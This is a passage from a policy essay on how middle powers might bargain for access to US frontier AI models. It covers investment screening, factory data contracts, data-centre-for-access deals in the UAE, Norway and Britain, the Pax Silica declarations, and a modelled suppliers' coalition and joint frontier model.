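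The legal test could be a bigger obstacle than the thresholds. Governments can block a deal to protect security or public order, but not simply because the company may become valuable. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary, which had tried to protect its supply of building materials by stopping a foreign-owned company from buying a gravel quarry. The buyer in that case was established in the EU, so the ruling does not settle what a government could do about Prometheus. But it suggests that a government would have a weak case for blocking a deal because it may need the factory for AI, unless it had evidence of a threat to defence or essential services.

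Screening can be expensive for owners. If a foreign company offers €1 billion and the best domestic bidder offers €700 million, a veto costs the owner €300 million for the benefit of everybody else. The government could share that cost. In 2018, Germany had a state-owned bank buy 20% of the electricity grid operator 50Hertz to keep the stake from a Chinese company. Doing the same for every promising machine maker would be expensive, and officials are not obviously better than owners at guessing which ones AI will make valuable.

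Investors in young companies lose too, because many of them hope to sell to a large foreign buyer. If such sales become harder, they will pay less for shares when they first invest. The direct effect looks small so far, as EU governments blocked only about 1% of the investments they formally screened in 2024. But that figure leaves out buyers who never made an offer because they expected trouble.

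A government can also approve a sale with conditions, such as keeping research in the country or continuing to serve existing customers. Midea made promises about Kuka's jobs, sites and customer data, but they lasted only until the end of 2023. If Leicht is right that most of the value will come later, such promises would have to last much longer.

### Factory data as a bargaining asset

Even if a plant is not sold, its owner can still give away what makes it valuable. To keep American companies from rebuilding production at home, Leicht advises owners to modernise, add sensors and share the results quickly. But this turns skills that only the plant's workers had into data, which is much easier to copy.

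A foreign plant's data could make it profitable for an American company to rebuild the plant at home. If a new plant costs €300 million and making the part itself would save the company €20 million a year, it would take 15 years to recover the money. If the data helped the company avoid enough mistakes to halve the plant's cost, it would take seven and a half years.

TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that data alone would not be enough. TSMC announced its first plant there in 2020 and began volume production in late 2024. It already knew how to make the chips and sent its own engineers, but it still had to get permits, train staff and find suppliers. The risk is therefore greater for a plant whose main advantage is its machine settings than for one that depends on experienced workers and nearby suppliers.

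Brookings proposes federated training as a way for competing companies to improve a shared model. Each plant trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. This keeps the raw records private, though researchers have shown since 2019 that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from such changes. Even without an attack, the shared model learns how to run the process better, which may be the knowledge the plant wanted to protect.

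Contract terms can help:

- **No training without permission.** Anthropic and OpenAI already promise business customers this by default. The model can still read the plant's data while it works on the plant's own problems.
- **A private version of the model.** The developer adapts a model to the plant, and the plant controls who can use that version.
- **Limits on use.** The developer may not use the data to design or run a competing plant. The EU's Data Act has a similar rule against using a machine's data to build a rival machine, but its protection for the plant's own methods is less direct.
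- **Royalties.** The plant's owner receives a payment for every unit made in another plant that uses its data.
- **Data in return for access.** New data flows only as long as the plant gets the developer's best commercial model.

The first two are the easiest to check, because the plant can keep most of its data on its own computers. Limits on use are harder to enforce, because a plant owner would struggle to prove that a model's good advice to an American competitor came from the plant's data. The contract should therefore let an independent auditor inspect the training records. No contract with a developer can stop the US government from ordering that developer to cut off foreigners.

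Exchanging data for model access works best when a plant keeps changing its products or methods. When the plant adopts a new design or material, its old data loses value and the developer needs new measurements. A plant that has made the same part in the same way for twenty years has much less to offer once the developer has a copy of its data.

The developer could also buy a minority stake in the plant, so that it would lose money if it moved production elsewhere. The stake would give it a share of the profits and perhaps a say in how the plant is run. In Japan, if a listed robot maker owned the plant, the developer might have to notify the government before buying as little as 1% of the company's shares.

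## Offering data centres in exchange for model access

A country without advanced factories or a large drug industry may still have spare electricity, land and money. AI companies need places to put their chips, and a shortage of compute limits how many customers they can serve. Leicht proposes a trade called compute-for-access, in which a country hosts data centres for an AI company and receives guaranteed access to its models in return.

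### What a host can offer

Chatham House thinks energy could plausibly be the main limit on AI by 2030, and that it may give middle powers more leverage than anything else they need for a national AI industry. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuels, while Sweden, Canada and Finland have cool climates, so data centres there need less energy for cooling.

But getting power soon is worth more to a developer than getting it cheaply. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States that is worth about $10 billion over its life. They estimated how much value it would lose if conditions changed:

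| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one like Finland's | $60 million |

A cool climate is therefore worth about as much as opening one month earlier. Most of the cost of building a data centre goes on chips and other computer equipment, which cost about the same everywhere. The estimates rest on public data and many assumptions, so the ranking is more reliable than the figures.

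The same study estimates how long a project takes from approval to first operation. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is fastest at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Britain takes 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. These times leave out early planning and the year or so it takes to reach full capacity.

A government's most valuable offer may therefore be a quick permit and an early place in the queue for a grid connection. France has identified four sites near power stations where a data centre could connect almost immediately. Developers can also start with gas turbines on site, but these pollute and in most places cost more to run than a grid connection, and large ones can take two to three years to arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to subsidise electricity, because a data centre that opens on time should earn enough without help.

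Money is a weaker offer, since the largest US technology companies planned to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026. It may appeal more to developers that cannot pay for all the data centres they want.

### How the trade would work

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht describes a deal with roughly these steps:

1. The government offers a site, power and permits, so that a developer can have about a gigawatt running in one to two years.
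2. The AI company and its partners pay for the buildings and chips, and use them for inference.
3. The company promises access parity in writing, so the host's market gets each model when the US market does.
4. If Washington considers restricting exports, the company lobbies for an exemption for the host, because it does not want to break its contract and lose the data centre.

Leicht chose the time limit because a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months, and a company short of compute will not wait four years for one abroad. Most middle powers would struggle to meet this limit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues studied nine foreign countries and estimated a timeline of under two years only for the UAE, for a site a tenth of the size. A host could open a large site in phases, but Germany or South Korea would still need much faster approvals.

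AI companies have reasons to build abroad even if doing so is slightly slower. Voters in the United States increasingly oppose data centres, and legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new ones. A company with sites in several countries is also less exposed to the decisions of any one government.

The company could have a strong reason to lobby. At the prices Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, a 100-megawatt data centre running at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month, so a one-gigawatt data centre would earn about $2 billion a month. But the company risks losing that income only if the contract lets the host stop it from using the data centre. Otherwise, the company could cut off the host's customers and keep using the host's electricity to serve Americans.

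The host's bargaining power also changes over time. Before construction, the host competes with every other possible site. Afterwards, it has more leverage because the company cannot move the buildings. But the chips wear out or become outdated within three to six years, and the company can put their replacements somewhere else. A host should get the promise of model access in writing before construction starts, and could release electricity for later phases only if the company has kept that promise.

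### Commercial, restricted and government access

Access parity covers models on general sale. The LessWrong essay *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* similarly urges middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms that US companies get. Leicht considers this request reasonable.

Some models are too dangerous for general sale, so developers give them only to selected organisations. The best-known example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which in April 2026 gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos 5, to look for flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June, the company announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government.

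Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Leicht expects the US government to set such standards in future, covering a firm's cybersecurity, general security and ties to China. SK Telecom lost its access within days over alleged ties to China.

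Hosting data centres does not seem to have counted for much. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list of 14 countries from the Financial Times:

- **Europe:** Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea
- **North America:** Canada

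The UAE and Norway, which both host large projects for US companies, are not on the list, but it is incomplete, so they may have been included without being named. Britain is missing too, but Anthropic had already planned to give British banks access in April, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

A country that wants this kind of access would probably do better to secure its banks, power companies and telephone networks than to offer another data centre. Securing them can be expensive, especially if it means replacing Chinese equipment in a telephone network.

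Government access means that ministries, armed forces or intelligence agencies can use such models. Latent Space's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* (2026) relays a report that NATO and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, would be among those getting Mythos. Leicht thinks guarantees of government access are much harder to negotiate and depend mainly on shared security standards. Hosting data centres could still help a little by giving someone in Washington a reason to suggest an exception for an ally.

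### The Emirati, Norwegian and British deals

Two of these deals began under the name Stargate, which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank use for their joint plan to build AI data centres. The third included a Stargate project in Britain.

| | UAE | Norway | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Planned capacity | 5 gigawatts, starting with 1 | 230 megawatts, later 520 | Stargate UK: up to 8,000 processors, later 31,000 |
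| Who pays | G42 and its partners; $30 billion for the first gigawatt | Nscale and Aker build; Microsoft rents | US companies, which pledged £31 billion in total |
| What the host got | US chips, later easier export rules | Investment and a promise of some local computing capacity | Investment pledges and plans for joint research |
| Delayed or dropped | Chip deliveries and the single-site plan | OpenAI's direct purchase of capacity | Government talks and Stargate UK |
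| Latest known state | First 200 megawatts built | Microsoft due to rent more processors from 2027 | Deal stalled, Stargate UK paused |

#### The UAE

G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the Emirati project. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other US technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. Leicht thinks the UAE could not have demanded more, because even letting it have the chips was contentious in Washington.

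The chips came slowly. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved enough for a 100-megawatt data centre, but only a first batch had arrived by the following July. On 14 July 2026, the department moved the UAE into the same export category as long-standing NATO allies, which lifted the restrictions on AI chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) suggests that the administration wanted to revive the investments and reward a supporter in the war with Iran. It also points to financial ties between Trump's family and G42's royal owner. The UAE is the clearest case of a host gaining something from the US government, but it is unclear how much the data centres contributed to the decision, given the many other possible reasons for it.

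The war has made the Gulf a riskier place to build. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Iran later threatened Stargate UAE. Reuters' sources say the UAE now plans to spread most of the project across the country and put some of it underground, although G42 says work is going as planned. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a long war would make a data centre in the UAE worth 7.8% less than one in the United States.

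Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that the attacks did not end the Gulf's AI ambitions, and construction has continued. The first two buildings of the UAE–US AI Campus were complete by 8 December 2026 (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site has begun pre-operational testing. The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* says the first phase has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name.

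#### Norway

The Norwegian site is in Narvik, north of the Arctic Circle, where hydropower is plentiful. The British company Nscale and the Norwegian investment firm Aker planned to own half each and install 100,000 Nvidia processors by the end of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*. They also intended to give Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority for some of the computing capacity, but this would not guarantee them access to OpenAI's models.

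OpenAI was due to take about half the initial capacity at Stargate Norway but never reached an agreement with Nscale, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to rent about 30,000 processors there, on top of an earlier commitment of $6.2 billion. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that the new rental starts in 2027. OpenAI now plans to lease capacity through Microsoft instead, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*.

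Norway kept the investment, but the episode shows a weakness in trading data centres for model access. A developer that has put little of its own money into a site can leave cheaply, and it has little reason to lobby Washington for the host. A host should therefore ask the company that will run the models to promise access, and require it to pay a large deposit or commit to several years of rent.

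#### Britain

Britain's Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States was a non-binding memorandum on AI, nuclear power and quantum computing. It was to take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade deal, which left it open to disputes about other goods. In December 2025, the United States brought food safety standards into the talks. Leicht says in *Import Imperatives* that the deal has stalled, though much of it pointed in the right direction.

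OpenAI had paused Stargate UK by April 2026. The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Secures Former OpenAI "Stargate" Site in Norway for AI Infrastructure* attributes the pause to high energy costs and uncertain regulation. Leicht also mentions copyright. He concludes that hosts should make deals with AI companies, because Washington can use a deal between governments to demand concessions in unrelated fields. But the pause suggests that companies can be unreliable partners too.

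#### No published guarantee

The published terms of the three deals do not guarantee the host access to the same models as the US market. Leicht told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that this guarantee was not yet part of any deal framework, though he expected it in later ones. South Korea's agreements with US companies the following month did not include such a promise either. Private contracts may contain unannounced terms, but as far as is publicly known, trading data centres for model access is still a proposal.

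### Whether a promise would hold

A US company has to obey its government whatever it has promised a host country, and a data centre in Norway or Britain would not have protected local users from the June 2026 order. Commercial contracts also commonly excuse a company from delivering if a government order prevents it. A host country could ask, for example, for the right to take over part of the data centre if model access stops for more than a month. It could then at least run open models there, if US rules on the chips allowed it.

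Leicht thinks Washington would often grant a narrow exemption if companies such as Nvidia and Anthropic asked for one. That may be right, but no AI company is known to have won an exemption for a country because that country hosts a data centre.

A local data centre also leaves the host dependent on foreign models and foreign chips. Even a model that runs locally soon becomes outdated if its developer stops updating it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept this but argue that a government can tax and inspect a data centre on its own territory and require it to keep certain data in the country. Chatham House likewise sees "partial sovereignty gains" in local data centres, even when foreign firms build them.

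How much hosting helps depends on what the country fears. Leicht separates three risks:

- **Higher prices.** The best protection is being able to switch to another supplier, so a data centre that can run only one company's models may make this worse.
- **Reduced supply.** When compute is short, a developer may give its American customers priority. Hosting helps most here, especially if the contract reserves part of the data centre for local users.
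- **A complete cut-off.** A country can run its most sensitive systems in a secure data centre of its own and keep a weaker model from a trusted ally, such as France's Mistral, as a fallback. It cannot remove the risk entirely.

In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht questions whether any country can become an "AI oil state". Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more hopeful, and think even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing power could give a country or bloc influence if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. But they also expect AI data centres to need more than 100 gigawatts by 2030, so a country hosting one gigawatt would have less than 1% of the total. Unlike an oil exporter, which owns its oil, a host would be switching off an American company's chips, and could expect Washington to stop it from buying more.

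### Power, water and local opposition

At full size, the Emirati project could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, roughly 6% of Norway's annual generation.

Reed suggested to Leicht that citizens would dislike both the data centres and the looser rules needed to build them quickly. Leicht replied that a data centre is just a box in the countryside that a company like Amazon has paid for, and that narrow exemptions from the rules would be enough. This is a fair answer about the building, but other electricity customers may pay for new power lines through their bills unless the government makes the developer pay.

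A government can also give faster connections to data centres that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could connect another 110 gigawatts of data centres if data centres cut their demand 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year.

A data centre's water use can cause as much anger as its electricity use. In 2023, during a severe drought, Uruguayans protested against a planned Google data centre that would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. Google switched to air cooling, which saves water but generally uses more electricity.

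### Countries with neither industry nor spare power

More than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, and Africa and South America have almost none, according to Oxford University data reported by the NZ Herald. Some of these countries could become hosts. OpenAI has announced a Stargate project in Argentina, which has plenty of gas and wind. Kenya would find it harder because its national electricity demand peaks at only about 2.4 gigawatts, and the geothermal data centre that Microsoft and G42 announced there in 2024 might one day reach a gigawatt.

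Skilled workers are one alternative. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* found that the software-engineering communities of Ethiopia, Rwanda and Kenya were growing more than those of any other countries it studied, but warned that these countries could lose the benefit if graduates had no compute to work with. AI agents that write software have since made it riskier to rely on software engineers. Engineers who adapt foreign models to local hospitals, farms and government offices may stay valuable longer than those who write routine code for clients abroad.

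Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* warns that middle-income countries may end up hosting data centres without any say in how companies use them. It suggests that Brazil build open models trained on Portuguese and regional data, and that Mexico use AI to deepen its role in North American manufacturing while insisting on joint control of important data. Both countries have more industry to build on than most of Africa. The paper suggests that countries such as Nigeria use government purchasing to support technology in local languages, and require companies to store some sensitive data locally.

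These policies could make AI more useful at home, but they would give a government little to bargain with. Developers can often collect text in a local language without a deal, and they may leave a small market if complying with the storage rules costs too much.

Countries that cannot offer large data centres can still get help from developers that want new users or a good reputation. In February 2026, Anthropic and Rwanda's government signed a three-year memorandum on using Claude in health, education and government software. Rwanda did not have to host a gigawatt of chips in return, but it would have little to withhold if Anthropic or the US government ended the arrangement. Rwanda would be safer if its hospitals and schools could switch to another company's model, or to an open one that runs on modest local hardware.

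## Acting as a group: Pax Silica, a suppliers' coalition and a joint model

Even the Netherlands, whose machines nobody else can make, won little from Washington when it negotiated alone. Middle powers could try to do better as a group. About 25 governments have joined Pax Silica, which the United States leads. Under other proposals, middle powers would bargain with Washington together, or pool their money to build their own frontier model.

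### What Pax Silica's members have signed

Pax Silica is a US State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed the founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

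The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about 500 words long, and many of its verbs are noncommittal, such as "recognize", "encourage" and "seek". Members encourage partnerships at every level of the supply chain, including frontier models. They want to depend less on unreliable suppliers, protect investors from dumping and cooperate on guarding sensitive technology. They come closest to promising model access when they say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. They don't define a trusted partner or set a date, and a government could cut off another member without breaking any rule in the text.

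In June 2026, Washington ordered that foreigners be cut off from Anthropic's new models, including citizens of Pax Silica members. The EU joined Pax Silica anyway. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the signature on 25 June, five days before Washington lifted the controls, and presented it as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty". According to Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, a Global Times article that relays a Euronews report, France instead saw an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Commission confirmed that the declaration is a political statement and is not legally binding.

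Nine countries joined in the same week at a summit in Washington. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* lists them as Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama.

Membership counts differ slightly. Open Magazine gives 24 signatories after the summit, while ITIF counted 25 by August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. That matches ITIF's figure without Taiwan, which Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists as a guest. Critics of the initiative often point out that Canada and Mexico are not members.

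Governments have signed three separate documents under the Pax Silica name, and none of them is binding:

| Document | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, about 25 by August 2026 | Secure supply chains for AI |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Wider use of AI and growth-friendly rules |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure |

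Helberg launched the AI Opportunity Statement at the June summit, less than two weeks after his own government issued its order on Fable 5. IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

Pax Silica has little public money so far. In March 2026, the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not determine from public records how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full $250 million would be under 1% of the cost of the first gigawatt of data centres in the UAE. The department has also offered up to $50 million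 for a system that checks cargo and speeds trusted shipments through customs, starting in Panama.

### The August letter and the San Francisco Declaration

In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. According to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026), the letter would tell them that they cannot also belong to China's rival AI framework, although the draft never names China. It reads, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Kazakhstan prompted the letter by joining Pax Silica in June and then the Chinese framework, and is the only country known to have joined both. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether officials would change the wording first.

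Kazakhstan has minerals that both sides want, so joining both groups was sensible because it kept both interested in buying them. The letter would remove that option and give members nothing new in exchange. A government that agrees to stay out of the Chinese framework gives up some bargaining power and should ask for something definite in return, such as access parity.

The ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November were Pax Silica's seven founders and India, Qatar and the UAE, which had joined before the June summit. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes two kinds of assets they want to protect. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, parts and the know-how to make them, especially where they could give an enemy a military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power systems,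 communications networks and the digital platforms that connect them.

The signatories plan five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure industrial hubs
- the security and resilience of technology.

None of the five groups deals with access to frontier models. The group on technology security could still affect access, because Leicht expects allies to need shared security standards before Washington lets them use restricted models such as Mythos 5. Allies would be better off with standards they helped write than with standards Washington set alone.

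The United States could also use the group to ask for tighter export controls on companies like ASML. For now, the declaration creates no trade bans, tariffs or treaty obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, adds that the signatories have no common list of technologies to control. It also reports that some EU members find the American rules too broad and fear losing control over their own technology policy.

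That may explain why no EU country was among the first ten. The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days, but there seems to have been no public confirmation by early December. A Dutch signature would matter more than most because of ASML.

China objects to the whole project. Its foreign ministry said countries should not form closed and exclusive circles in AI, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of blockading the supply chain. China's own licensing of rare earths weakens the complaint, but members that depend on Chinese magnets have to take China's displeasure seriously.

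Opposition also comes from inside member countries. The Philippine government has agreed to develop a large industrial hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. Maxwell reports that tens of thousands of people have protested and that more than 70 organisations have formed a network against the project, which they say could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The government itself estimates that the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. That is about twelve times as much as the Google data centre that Uruguayans protested against in 2023.

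### Integration or one-sided dependence

In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht welcomes the initiative because he thinks alliances need more than shared values to survive changes of government. In his view, neither values nor strategic logic has kept the Western alliance stable in recent years. He wants allies to back up their ties with "hard leverage and mutual dependency", which he sees as the main idea behind Pax Silica. An American president who dislikes European governments would then still have a reason to treat them well, provided they keep making "something America wants".

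Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, sees a one-sided dependence instead, because the United States can revoke access to its models at once. The effects of a cut-off support his view. If the Netherlands stopped selling scanners or South Korea stopped selling memory, the machines and chips already installed would keep working. But most customers use frontier models through the developer's own computers, so their access can end within hours, as it did in June 2026.

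The ally would therefore suffer most of the harm early in a dispute. That could change after several months, once shortages of memory or chemicals began to slow American data centres. An ally has leverage only if it can last that long, which is one reason to keep a weaker model in reserve.

Leicht could accept all this and still defend Pax Silica as a move in the right direction. The declaration itself doesn't create the mutual dependence he wants, which would have to come from factories and contracts. Pax Silica might bring more of these to countries like Japan and South Korea, but it might also weaken their position. One of its aims is to expand production in trusted countries. If it helps India or the Philippines make things that only Japan or South Korea makes now, the group as a whole becomes more secure, but the older suppliers become easier to replace.

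Chatham House calls alignment with one superpower a bet that it will remain "willing and able to provide access over the long term". It advises countries that make this bet to practise informed dependence, which means putting the terms in writing, knowing what they are exchanging and monitoring the risks. Pax Silica does not yet meet this standard because its declaration contains no terms on access. Bean acknowledges that critics find the initiative unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. The June order is therefore good evidence against relying on membership for protection, but weaker evidence against joining, since a seat in the working groups requires little of a member and might help it get better terms later.

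### The proposal for a suppliers' coalition

After the Fable 5 shutdown, Judith Dada proposed in the Economist that middle powers combine their strengths to secure access to American models. guywj took up the idea in reply to an essay by Leicht, which estimated that a joint frontier model would cost $500 billion. guywj worried that readers would conclude that nothing cheaper was worth trying, and suggested first forming a coalition that uses the leverage its members already have.

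The strengths on Dada's list would work quite differently in a dispute:

| Country | Strength | What withholding it would do |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Stop deliveries of new AI processors once stocks ran out |
| Netherlands | ASML's machines | Slow the building of new chip factories |
| Japan | Semiconductor equipment | Slow new factories too; withholding photoresist would stop existing ones |
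| Canada, Norway | Energy | Depends on how many US data centres they host |
| Germany | Industrial data | Slow the improvement of future industrial models |
| Britain | Talent and security expertise | Very little, since a government cannot easily stop people from changing jobs |

South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could put pressure on Washington. The other strengths are better used as offers. Taiwan could add more pressure than any country on the list, but it would be taking an enormous risk because it relies on the United States for its defence.

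If several suppliers withheld their products together, the damage would be less than the sum of what each could do alone. An AI processor needs a Dutch machine to print it and, in most cases, Korean memory to work with. Once one of these runs out, withholding the other does little extra damage. Pooling could still make the threat take effect sooner, because a shortage of memory would hurt long before a shortage of new Dutch machines. Washington would also have to find substitutes for several products at once, and could not ask one member to fill the orders that another refused. In 2019, by contrast, Samsung got around Japan's controls on photoresist with the help of a joint venture in Belgium.

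Acting together should help most against retaliation, where the Netherlands was weakest. The United States can easily threaten one small country with tariffs or hold back the parts that ASML needs. If it did the same to the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea together, it would lose much more trade and damage several military alliances while competing with China. But if the United States were willing to accept these consequences, it would still be the stronger side, since all three countries depend on it for their security.

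### Why members might settle separately

guywj concedes that Washington might pick off the members one by one. Suppose, for illustration, that the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan demand guaranteed model access together. If all three hold firm, each gains 20. If anyone leaves, the demand fails, and each country that stayed loses 10 to retaliation. Washington offers each country a separate deal worth 12.

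If a member thinks the others will hold firm with probability p, its expected payoff from staying is 20p − 10(1 − p). This is more than the 12 it would get from a separate deal only if p is above about 73%. If the member thinks each of its two partners is 90% reliable, the chance that both hold is 81%, and it stays. At 85% each, the chance is 72%, and it takes the separate deal, even though all three countries would be better off if they all held out. Each member also knows that the others are making the same calculation, so even a rumour that one is talking to Washington could break up the group.

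A larger group is harder to hold together if every member is essential. If six members consider each other 90% reliable, each sees only a 59% chance that the other five will all keep their commitments. A coalition should therefore build its threat around a few suppliers and let other countries join in roles that the threat does not depend on.

The record of 2025 is discouraging for a coalition. When the United States threatened tariffs, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Britain each made their own deal, and South Korea asked for chip terms at least as good as Taiwan's. South Korea has since gone further on its own, with SK getting priority for Nvidia's newest systems in July 2026. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that Britain, South Korea and Japan still felt fairly good about their separate relationships with Washington. That would make them hard to win over, and two of them have products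 the coalition could not do without. The Elcano Royal Institute similarly thinks a divided Europe is easier for Washington to manage and has less bargaining power.

The companies also have their own interests. SK hynix has sold more than half of its output for 2027 and 2028 under contract, much of it presumably to American buyers, and ASML could lose its supply of American parts. Each government would need the legal power to stop its companies' exports, and all of them would have to use it at about the same time. In the EU, national governments issue the export licences, so the Commission could not promise ASML's machines on behalf of the Dutch government.

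### What could hold the group together

Members could discourage one another from leaving by each putting up a deposit, which they would lose if they made a separate deal. In the example, a deposit worth 10 would reduce the value of a separate deal to 2, and a member would stay as long as it thought there was more than a 40% chance that the others would too. The deposit could be money or access to joint work that members value, such as a shared data centre.

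They could also share the cost of retaliation. If a common fund reduced the loss from a failed attempt from 10 to 2, a member would stay at any chance above about 64%. That helps less than the deposit, but finance ministers might accept it more easily. Since December 2023, an EU law has allowed the bloc to respond jointly with tariffs and other measures when a foreign government uses trade to pressure a member state. The law does not cover Japan or South Korea, and the EU would have to agree to use it.

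A modest demand would help the coalition most. Washington would give up little by granting access parity in the commercial market, because American companies already want to sell their models abroad, so it might agree even if it doubted the group's threat. Demanding Mythos 5 for every member's armed forces would give the United States a much stronger reason to break up the coalition.

The group could also present its proposal as an offer. Its members would keep their best equipment and memory out of China and expand supply for American buyers, and Washington would guarantee parity in return. An offer gives the United States less reason to retaliate, which makes it easier for a nervous member to stay. Most of the likely members already belong to Pax Silica and could raise the offer there, although the United States leads that forum.

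guywj argues that if the coalition fell apart, it would at least have been a cheap test of whether the members could manage something larger. It would be cheap in money. But South Korea cut its dependence on Japanese hydrogen fluoride after a single round of controls, and the United States would probably respond to a threat in the same way, with more subsidies for Micron and more pressure on TSMC to move production. A coalition that made threats and then collapsed could leave its members with less leverage than before. One that had only made an offer would lose much less.

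### A joint frontier model as the fallback

If neither integration nor bargaining secures access, middle powers could try to build a frontier model together. Leicht guesses that this would cost around $500 billion over four years and take about three million Nvidia Blackwell chips.

The plan would cost $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the largest US technology companies planned to spend on compute in 2026. Leicht would ideally have the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan share the cost. Their combined output is roughly $35 trillion a year, so the cost would be less than 0.4% of it. He thinks a realistic first group is smaller, with Canada, as much of Europe as possible and perhaps Australia and New Zealand. If the whole EU took part, the cost would be about 0.5% of that group's output.

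The chips are a bigger problem. The project would need three million processors, more than a hundred times the 27,500 that Noetra, the Japanese venture for robot models, plans to use. The Norwegian site in Narvik has 230 megawatts planned for 100,000 processors. At that ratio, three million would need about 7 gigawatts, more than is planned for the whole UAE campus. Even a 100-megawatt data centre in Germany takes an estimated 42 months from approval to first operation, which would leave six months of a four-year project.

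Leicht would set the project up like this:

1. Governments pay their whole share into one pot on the first day and cannot get it back, so nobody gains by leaving early.
2. The pot funds a private company that works just like an existing frontier lab and hires engineers from other labs at very high pay.
3. Each government appoints one person who understands the technology to deal with the company's board. Otherwise, governments leave the company alone.

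This design solves part of the defection problem, since a country that leaves forfeits its money. But it also requires parliaments to give up control over very large sums, which they rarely do. Countries that fund public projects on this scale usually each demand jobs and sites at home.

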